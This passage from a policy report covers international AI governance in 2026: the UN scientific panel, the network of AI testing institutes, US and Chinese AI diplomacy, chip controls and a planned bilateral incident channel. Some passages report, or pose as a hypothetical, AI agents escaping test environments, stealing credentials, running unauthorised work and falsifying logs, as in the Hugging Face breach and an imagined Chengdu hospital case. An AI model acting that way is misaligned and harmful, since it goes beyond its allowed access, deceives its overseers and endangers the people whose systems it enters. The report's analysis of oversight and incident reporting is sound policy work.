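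Bengio, who also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the user wants), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty about one as reassuring.

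In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the panel's choice of case and how the panel framed it. They argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, which diverts attention from ordinary company liability.

The panel called the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices the "default interpretation", and its brief lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. But it said the other possibility, that training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own, was more concerning. The two explanations call for different policies. Fines and inspections could prevent most repeats if careless isolation was the main cause, but if training is at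 fault, better isolation will work only until an agent is capable enough to get around it. The evidence from the summer fits both explanations, because a misaligned agent would also be easiest to notice in a badly guarded test.

### Independent of whom?

Governments wanted the panel to be independent, but they disagreed about what threatened its independence. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it.

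Both positions have merit. A panel that governments can steer may soften findings they dislike, while one cut off from them may study questions that few governments are asking and neglect others, such as how AI could help hospitals and schools. The richer countries largely got the structure they wanted, since governments do not review or approve the findings. Developing countries got a broad agenda and members from every region.

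Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms, Oweke notes. Such ties are hard to avoid when so much of the relevant expertise is in industry, but they increase the need for clear rules on conflicts of interest. The founding resolution did not explain how the panel should adopt such rules. Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

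Governments also wanted to limit the influence of the UN itself, whose agencies compete for money and mandates. Oweke reports that member states preferred a secretariat drawn from several agencies to one run by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office and its head, Amandeep Gill, now coordinate the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The panel says the secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

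A different criticism, made by McNeil (2026) in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, is that no change of procedure could make the panel's work apolitical, because deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already a political choice. For instance, the panel warns that a few companies control AI, but it also favours spreading AI quickly, which would bring those companies more customers. McNeil is right that evidence alone cannot settle how to weigh these aims, but it can narrow the dispute. A government may rank access above safety, but it should not do so in the belief that developers can reliably control their agents.

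### Institutes that test models together

Reviews of existing research depend on the quality of the underlying tests, which the network of AI safety institutes tries to improve. The network followed from an ambition leaders set out in Seoul, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

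In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. Officially, the new name reflected a focus on the science of evaluation. It also removed the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. The technical title probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network.

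The network's early joint exercises dealt with progressively harder kinds of test.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented answers to questions about a supplied text, and ability in several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore (leading), Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea | Two open-weight models in ten languages, on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards |
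| July 2025 | The same nine | Agents built on open and closed models, on leaks of sensitive information and fraud (led by Singapore) and on cybersecurity (led by Britain) |

The pilot in November 2024 showed that small differences in method could change a model's results even when the institutes thought they were running the same test. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 30 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of 30 per cent, while one that allows five and counts any success will record 83 per cent. If a capability threshold is set at 50 per cent, only the second institute will report that the model has crossed it, even though both ran their tests properly.

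Language differences also make it harder to assess risks. In the February 2025 exercise, the institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in languages including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The strength of a model's safeguards and the reliability of the grading both varied with the language and the type of harm, and an AI model used as a judge did not always agree with human reviewers. An institute that tests only in English may therefore pass a model that is less safe for people who use it in other languages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data.

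The participants in the July 2025 exercise focused more on how to test agents than on the agents' scores. That was sensible, because an agent's score depends on its tools, its instructions and how long it is allowed to work, as well as on the underlying model. But it also makes the exercise weak evidence about which agents are safe.

China is not a member of the network and took no part in any of these exercises. The risk of exposing secrets is a reason to exclude China from tests of hacking ability, but a weaker reason to exclude it from work on translation, grading and how many attempts a model gets. If Chinese and American testers use different methods, neither government will have much reason to trust the other's statement that a model is below a danger threshold.

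### Is this a climate panel for AI?

People often compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence. Governments have less control over the bodies that assess AI.

| Body | How often it reports | What governments do | United States | China |
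|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Every six or seven years | Approve the summaries | – | – |
| International AI Safety Report | About once a year | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Declined to back the 2026 edition | Nominated an adviser |
| UN scientific panel | Once a year, with briefs in between | Appoint the members | Voted against the members | Voted for them |
| Network of institutes | After joint exercises | Run the tests through their institutes | Founding member | Outside |

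A government that has gone through a summary and approved it will find it harder to dismiss the science later. But approval takes time, and Oweke notes that it has become more difficult at the IPCC as climate change has become more politicised. For AI, the delay could make the result useless. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a study in which the length of some software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, the length would grow more than a thousandfold in a six-year cycle, and three- to eightfold in the year between two annual reports.

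The thematic briefs are a reasonable answer to this problem, but they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the panel released the first brief as an "advance unedited version". An assessment produced within weeks cannot also be checked by many outsiders, so for a fast-moving incident governments will probably need both a quick assessment and a more widely checked one.

AI researchers often need a developer's cooperation to examine the systems they study, whereas climate scientists can measure temperatures and atmospheric gases without an oil company's permission. The UN panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance depends largely on the companies' goodwill. The panel's own task is to synthesise existing research, and it cannot order a company to hand over records.

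Open-weight models partly avoid this problem because anyone can test them, and the network's first two exercises focused on them. The most capable closed models remain harder to study. Even after the Hugging Face breach, outside review was limited. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but METR made clear that its review would be brief and would answer specific questions, without fully investigating the cause.

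Climate scientists also have agreed units for what they count, but there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each maintain a database of incidents, and EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious ones. If one source counts a chatbot's bad medical advice and another counts only breaches of computer systems, their totals cannot be combined or used to show a trend.

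Even the Hugging Face breach, one of the best-documented cases so far, has no agreed classification. OpenAI called it a cyber incident, the UN panel treated it as evidence of misalignment, and Tucker and colleagues saw corporate misbehaviour. Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control excludes it. The UN panel defines loss of control more loosely, as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, so whether the breach qualifies depends on how strictly one reads "reliably". A government would have to choose a definition before it could tell whether such events are becoming more common, and the United States and China have no body in which their testers could choose one together.

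## What do the United States and China each want from AI diplomacy?

The American and Chinese governments published plans for AI diplomacy three days apart in July 2025. In its plan, the United States aims to win customers and allies for American technology and to keep the best chips from China. China aims in its plan to spread access to AI through the United Nations and to remove barriers to technology, which would include American chip controls. Neither government has acted entirely in line with its plan.

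### From Biden to Trump

The Biden administration discussed the dangers of frontier AI with other governments at Bletchley Park and Seoul while restricting exports of the chips needed to build it. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled chip exports to much of the world but exempted certain allies. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the rule would keep the most advanced AI from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia objected that the rule would stifle competition and waste the American lead.

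Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the rule. Their alternative, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), proposes selling the "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American alliance. They reasoned that countries that cannot buy from America will buy from its rivals and come to depend on them. The plan also directs officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and to press allies to copy American export controls. Tariffs are one possible penalty for allies that sell China what the United States withholds.

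The administration kept part of the safety agenda. The plan tells officials to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because adversaries will soon have models that pose similar risks. But Washington now treats these risks mainly as a matter of its own national security. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* notes that the plan describes other countries largely as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into line.

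### Selling American AI

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on 23 July 2025. Groups of companies apply under a lead company and must offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications as one package. Officials presume that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value comes from the United States, and they exclude Chinese companies, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. Approved groups can get introductions to foreign governments, faster reviews of export licences and referrals for federal finance.

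The Commerce Department received 78 applications for its AI export programme. In November 2026 it chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, as reported in INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026). Applications for help with particular foreign deals were not due to open until 30 November, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), so it is too early to judge how much companies will sell through the programme.

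White House adviser Michael Kratsios presented the programme in New Delhi as a route to AI sovereignty, a state's ability to obtain, run and govern AI without depending on one foreign supplier or government. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that no country can build everything itself, so an independent country should buy the best technology and run it under its own laws. He said of American suppliers, "They build it; it's yours", and offered loans, volunteer engineers and a place for local companies in the American packages.

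This advice is realistic for a country that cannot make chips. But a government that owns a data centre full of American chips still needs American permission to buy replacements, and it may need continued access to American models. In June 2026 Washington suspended foreign use of some of Anthropic's newest models, which showed that it could withdraw that access.

### The case against "globalist" rules

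Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said the United States would encourage the technology and watch it through the Department of Justice, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. He repeated the point at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. There he called "SI" (super intelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI since September) "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management, as quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

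Kratsios has explained this position most fully. The Indian Express reported that he told the Security Council in September, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand". He wants international bodies to share best practice so that each country can build its own expertise. Earlier, in New Delhi, he argued that AI governance must be local because people's needs differ. He also argued that rules against speculative risks protect large companies and shut out poorer countries, and that central control in the name of safety could serve tyranny. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he believes the world left unused for decades out of fear.

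His point about expertise is well supported, since an international regulator without its own experts would have to rely on what developers told it. But having its own experts gives a government no power over a foreign developer. Australia, for example, had an AI safety institute in 2026 and still learned about the Medicare breach from an email.

The preference for sharing knowledge over making rules also doesn't explain some of what the United States has done. It opposed the UN scientific panel, even though the panel doesn't regulate anyone. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs even declined to recommend policies. Yet the United States stayed in the network of AI safety institutes and sent working-level officials to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July.

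Washington does not object to international arrangements that it leads. In *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), the order that created the export programme, Trump said that other countries should adopt American "standards, and governance models". The State Department runs Pax Silica, a group that works to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. On 15 November, four days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. American officials can choose their partners in such groups, but not at the UN.

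### China's plan and the organisation in Shanghai

China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has thirteen points, most of them about development. It calls for leading countries to help poorer ones with data centres, joint laboratories, training and data. It also proposes international open-source communities and an end to technology barriers.

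One of the plan's thirteen points deals with safety, and it is more specific than anything in the New Delhi declaration. It proposes timely risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, a system for testing models, and shared information and emergency response when threats appear. Another point suggests that countries recognise each other's safety assessments. The measures are voluntary, and the plan sets no deadlines or danger thresholds for them.

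Beijing's best argument is that rules written by a few rich countries may protect those countries' companies, while the UN is the one forum where every state has a seat. China's emphasis on capacity-building also matches what many governments say they want. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

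China has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at an APEC leaders' meeting that Trump did not attend, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Ten are African, and none belongs to the G7 or the EU, according to the list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*.

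It is unclear how much progress the organisation had made by December. After an agreement is signed, a new body usually still needs ratification, staff and a budget before it can do much.

A separate organisation in Shanghai is somewhat at odds with the claim that the UN is the main channel. Tanner and colleagues see an ambition to build an alternative structure. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was more favourable at the launch, calling it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Either way, the organisation is of limited use for frontier safety because China is the only member with authority over leading developers. Even a good rule for reporting accidents would not apply to American companies.

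Membership does not mean choosing China over the United States. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement in July. Kenya, another founder, also helped found the network of AI safety institutes.

### Open models abroad, strict rules at home

Chinese companies have released open-weight models that other countries can use immediately. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models already underpin research and commercial products in many countries, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). A government that worries about dependence can run such a model on its own computers without a contract with an American supplier.

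China gains less leverage from releasing open models than a country that sells access through its own data centres, because it can't switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. It does gain familiarity and goodwill, and perhaps later customers for Chinese chips and services. The Trump administration takes the competition seriously enough to want leading open models "founded on American values".

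China regulates AI more tightly at home than the United States does, with rules on algorithms and training data and mandatory labels on AI-generated content. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. According to the same article, China's leadership sees domestic regulation and international competition as entirely separate matters. China's strictness at home is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits from abroad.

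On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

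Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, was blunter at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, saying that "development is paramount" and that regulation should make systems trustworthy without holding back the technology (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). This position seems reasonable for a country in second place, since a slowdown now could preserve the American lead, but it does not address Amodei's concern that safety research is falling behind.

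### How the chip controls work

Since October 2022, American companies, and many foreign ones that handle American chips, have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. By 2026 the requirement covered sales to about 40 countries and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery.

The controls covered the chips but not remote access to them. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips without a licence and rent them over the internet to a Chinese company, which could train a model on them without importing anything. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated such access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

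Trump blocked more chip sales to China in 2025, then said in July that he would let Nvidia and AMD resume some. His administration has since allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors under licence, VOA reported. But Nvidia said in its annual report that by the end of its 2026 financial year it was effectively shut out of the Chinese market for data-centre chips, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

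On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close the rental gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

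The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion to China. The rule exempts many American companies in those countries. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil had joined China's new organisation in July. The rule also formally repealed Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, replacing a worldwide system of chip controls with a narrower one.

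Domestic pressure helps explain the rule's timing. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) links it to reports that the department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. On 12 November three Republican committee chairmen had asked Congress to add four bills on the subject to the annual defence legislation, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*.

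### The copying dispute

Some Americans also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities without seeing its parameters, and for much less than those abilities cost to develop.

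Kratsios said in New Delhi that American companies recognised "tell-tale signs" of their own work in rivals' breakthroughs, but he named no company and gave no evidence. Amodei has called for measures to stop Chinese companies from training competing systems on the outputs of American models.

Such claims are hard for outsiders to settle. Two models may give similar answers because one was trained on the other's output, or because both were trained on a web full of AI-written text. The best evidence would be a developer's records of who queried its model, but the developer has commercial reasons to keep those private.

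If copying is widespread, chip controls delay China less than their supporters hope, because distillation needs less computing power than original research. Suspicion of copying also makes joint safety work harder. An American developer has reason to refuse a Chinese laboratory the extended access that a thorough safety test needs if it fears the laboratory will train on its model's answers.

### Do controls buy time or destroy trust?

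Amodei makes the strongest safety case for chip controls. He wants American developers to slow down until safety research catches up, and he wants controls to stop China from overtaking them in the meantime. Controls might also reduce the danger directly, because a developer with fewer chips will probably take longer to build a dangerous system.

A lead makes the world safer in the first way only if the leader uses it to be careful. Trump has promised not to, telling the General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Under his present policy, export controls preserve an American lead that the government has no plan to use for caution. They may also shorten that lead in the long run. Nvidia says its exclusion from China has helped competitors gain customers and developers, and in July Huawei showed a new system in Shanghai that links many chips to train large models.

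Critics in China argue that controls make cooperation impossible, or at least insincere. Xi said in July that countries should not stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

The record does not support the strongest version of this claim. China signed the Bletchley Declaration a year after the first controls, and later backed the UN panel and endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The Commerce Department issued its toughest rule yet three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, and the meeting still went ahead. But China gave up little by taking these steps. An agreement with real limits and inspections would need much more trust, and the reaction to Amodei is a bad sign. He combined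 a safety proposal with a plan to keep China behind, and the Global Times treated both as containment.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an export control that doubles the leader's lead also doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain, unless it increases enmity as well. If enmity also doubles, safety doesn't change. Nobody has measured how much export controls affect either the lead or enmity, so confident claims on both sides go beyond the evidence. Washington could offer to relax some controls in exchange for limits it could verify, but neither government's 2025 plan includes such a trade.

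### Shared aims and shared words

The United States and China agree on more than their speeches suggest. Both oppose slowing AI development and insist that each state should govern AI in its own territory. Each also wants developing countries to adopt AI quickly, preferably its own, and has offered to help. Kratsios promised Peace Corps volunteers, and Xi promised 5,000 training places. These shared aims explain how both governments could endorse the New Delhi declaration, but they do nothing to make frontier developers more careful.

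The United States and China have a more useful common interest in avoiding accidents and attacks that neither intends. The American plan includes preparing for AI incidents at home, and the Chinese plan proposes sharing information about threats. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security.

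Agreement can be shallower than it sounds, because the two governments often use the same word for different things.

| Word | In American policy | In Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Owning and running the best available technology, preferably American | Freedom to develop AI and regulate it without outside interference |
| Openness | Open competition between suppliers, with exceptions for adversaries | Open-source models and fewer barriers to technology, including chips |
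| Security | Chiefly keeping a military and technological lead, and preventing attacks | The same word in Chinese, *anquan*, also means safety, and officials extend it to political stability |

"Human control" is the most important example. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that neither government put this in a written statement. Xi also uses the phrase for AI in general, as he did at the Shanghai conference in July. That broader meaning could justify tests for loss of control, or closer state supervision of what models tell the public. Trump has not accepted a general duty to keep AI under human control.

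Even the military version leaves open the main question of what counts as human involvement. A human is "involved" both when an officer examines each target before a strike and when a commander switches on a system that then selects hundreds of targets by itself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

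## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

The United States and China have agreed in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that officials should hold talks on AI, and that each side should have a channel for contacting the other about AI incidents. They issued the nuclear statement in November 2024 and agreed on the channel in September 2026. These agreements do not limit what either country's companies may build.

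### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and agreed to start government talks on the risks of advanced AI. They also restored high-level military contacts, which China had cut off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

US and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after taking six months to arrange them. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US chip controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical questions, so Beijing seems to have treated the meeting mainly as diplomacy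 with Washington. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* describes the result as "very limited consensus", with no agreement.

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' written accounts, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had suspended arms control talks with the United States that July over American arms sales to Taiwan, so any shared statement on nuclear weapons was an achievement.

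The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system could still interpret radar data or recommend a response to the person who decides. In the false alarm of 1983, a human made the decision and the danger came from the warning system, which a rule like this would not have covered. Neither country can check that the other is keeping to the statement, and neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

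### What scientists did while officials were not talking

The two governments did not hold a second meeting after Geneva while Biden was in office, and Trump's return in January 2025 brought a trade war. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks about AI.

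Unofficial talks, known as "Track II" dialogues, continued. They let scholars, retired officials and scientists explore ideas without committing their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao is deputy director, began one on AI and national security in 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side. Participants worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, which matters because one Chinese word means both "safety" and "security".

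A second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together leading computer scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several "red lines". For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and none should carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. In Venice that September, they called for an international body through which national AI safety authorities would commit to incident reporting and contingency plans.

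Two years later, the two governments agreed to a channel that is a much smaller version of the Venice proposal. It would be hard to show that the scientists caused the agreement, because the agent breaches of summer 2026 gave both governments a more pressing reason. But because of the dialogues, experts from both countries had already drafted some definitions of an incident and lists of dangerous behaviours when officials wanted them, and knew whom to call.

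### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, promising a "protocol" on best practices to keep models away from "nonstate actors", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

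Neither government gains when a criminal group obtains a model that can help with hacking or pathogens, so keeping such models from criminals is a sensible place for rivals to start. But doing this fully would require a sacrifice from China, whose companies release strong open-weight models and would probably have to withhold some of them.

The two sides first held the dialogue on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it, and the two teams agreed to set up the incident channel, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called it the "first dialogue on AI" under the trade mechanism, so the two sides had in effect started again after Geneva.

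More senior officials now handle AI because it is part of the trade talks. Unlike the officials in Geneva, Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents and meet regularly. But a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could now stop the AI talks too, and neither man's staff specializes in testing models.

### Two texts from Washington

After the September summit, each government published its own list of results. The table compares the passages on AI. The American text comes from the White House fact sheet, as reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text comes from the list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

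| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" the US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" the China-US AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
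| The channel | An agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| The name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" | No mention |

The passages are so alike that officials probably negotiated the wording together and then changed the name of the technology. They differ on one fact, which is whether Xi accepted the new name. Chinese officials have not acted as though he did. Guo still used the term "AI" two days after China published its list, in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), and the official Chinese accounts of the November summit also kept the term.

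This is mostly a matter of presentation, but it could cause trouble in a crisis. An ordinary escaped agent is not superintelligence in the usual sense, so an official wanting to avoid an embarrassing notice could argue that the escape was not an "SI incident". A definition in a technical annex would solve the problem, whatever each government called the subject.

According to China's list, the two militaries would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The civilian and military channels would need to connect, because officers defending a military network might be the first to see a stray AI agent.

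### Shenzhen: what they wrote and what they said

Bessent added on 10 November that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Pre-release testing would be a real advance on the September texts, because it concerns how developers behave before anything goes wrong.

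Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said he wanted the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account lists one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but does not present human control of AI as something the two leaders agreed on.

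The Americans described more agreement in television interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC about the understanding on military decisions, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included it.

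Bessent's wording shows why a written agreement matters. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes an interview in which he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target and a missile defence system that fires within seconds, but the last might not cover either. Both presidents could have sincerely accepted what they heard in Shenzhen and still have accepted different rules.

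The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covers far less than the Shenzhen understanding, but each government published it, so either can quote it to the other. Trump and Xi could publish the Shenzhen understanding too at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. United Daily News also reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session of the AI dialogue.

### An agent in a hospital

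The September texts name no office to run the incident channel and do not define "incident". A hypothetical case shows what officials would have to settle.

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It steals a password, runs its own work on the hospital's servers and falsifies the logs, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The patient-record system fails, and the hospital turns ambulances away. Investigators trace the traffic to a data centre in Virginia.

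Everything they can see is consistent with an American intelligence operation. Researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The US government cannot explain an accident if it doesn't know the accident happened. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators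 at most four hours to report a serious cyber incident. In this case, the Chinese government could learn of the attack days before anyone in the US federal government learned of the agent.

Once Washington knows of an incident, it has to decide whether it is serious enough to tell Beijing. Triolo expects that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as the shutdown of a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many notices, since OpenAI alone has had to warn more than 100 organisations. Under Chan's threshold, neither government would warn the other while an agent was inside a hospital's systems but had not yet broken anything, which is when a warning would help most. Officials could combine the two by sending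 a routine notice of any intrusion into a hospital, power network or government system, and making an urgent call once an agent has caused damage.

The two governments also need to decide whether the channel is only for accidents. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government could pass on a warning that criminals were using a model to attack the other country. It is very unlikely to disclose its own covert operations, so the channel's record will be incomplete however the two governments define its scope.

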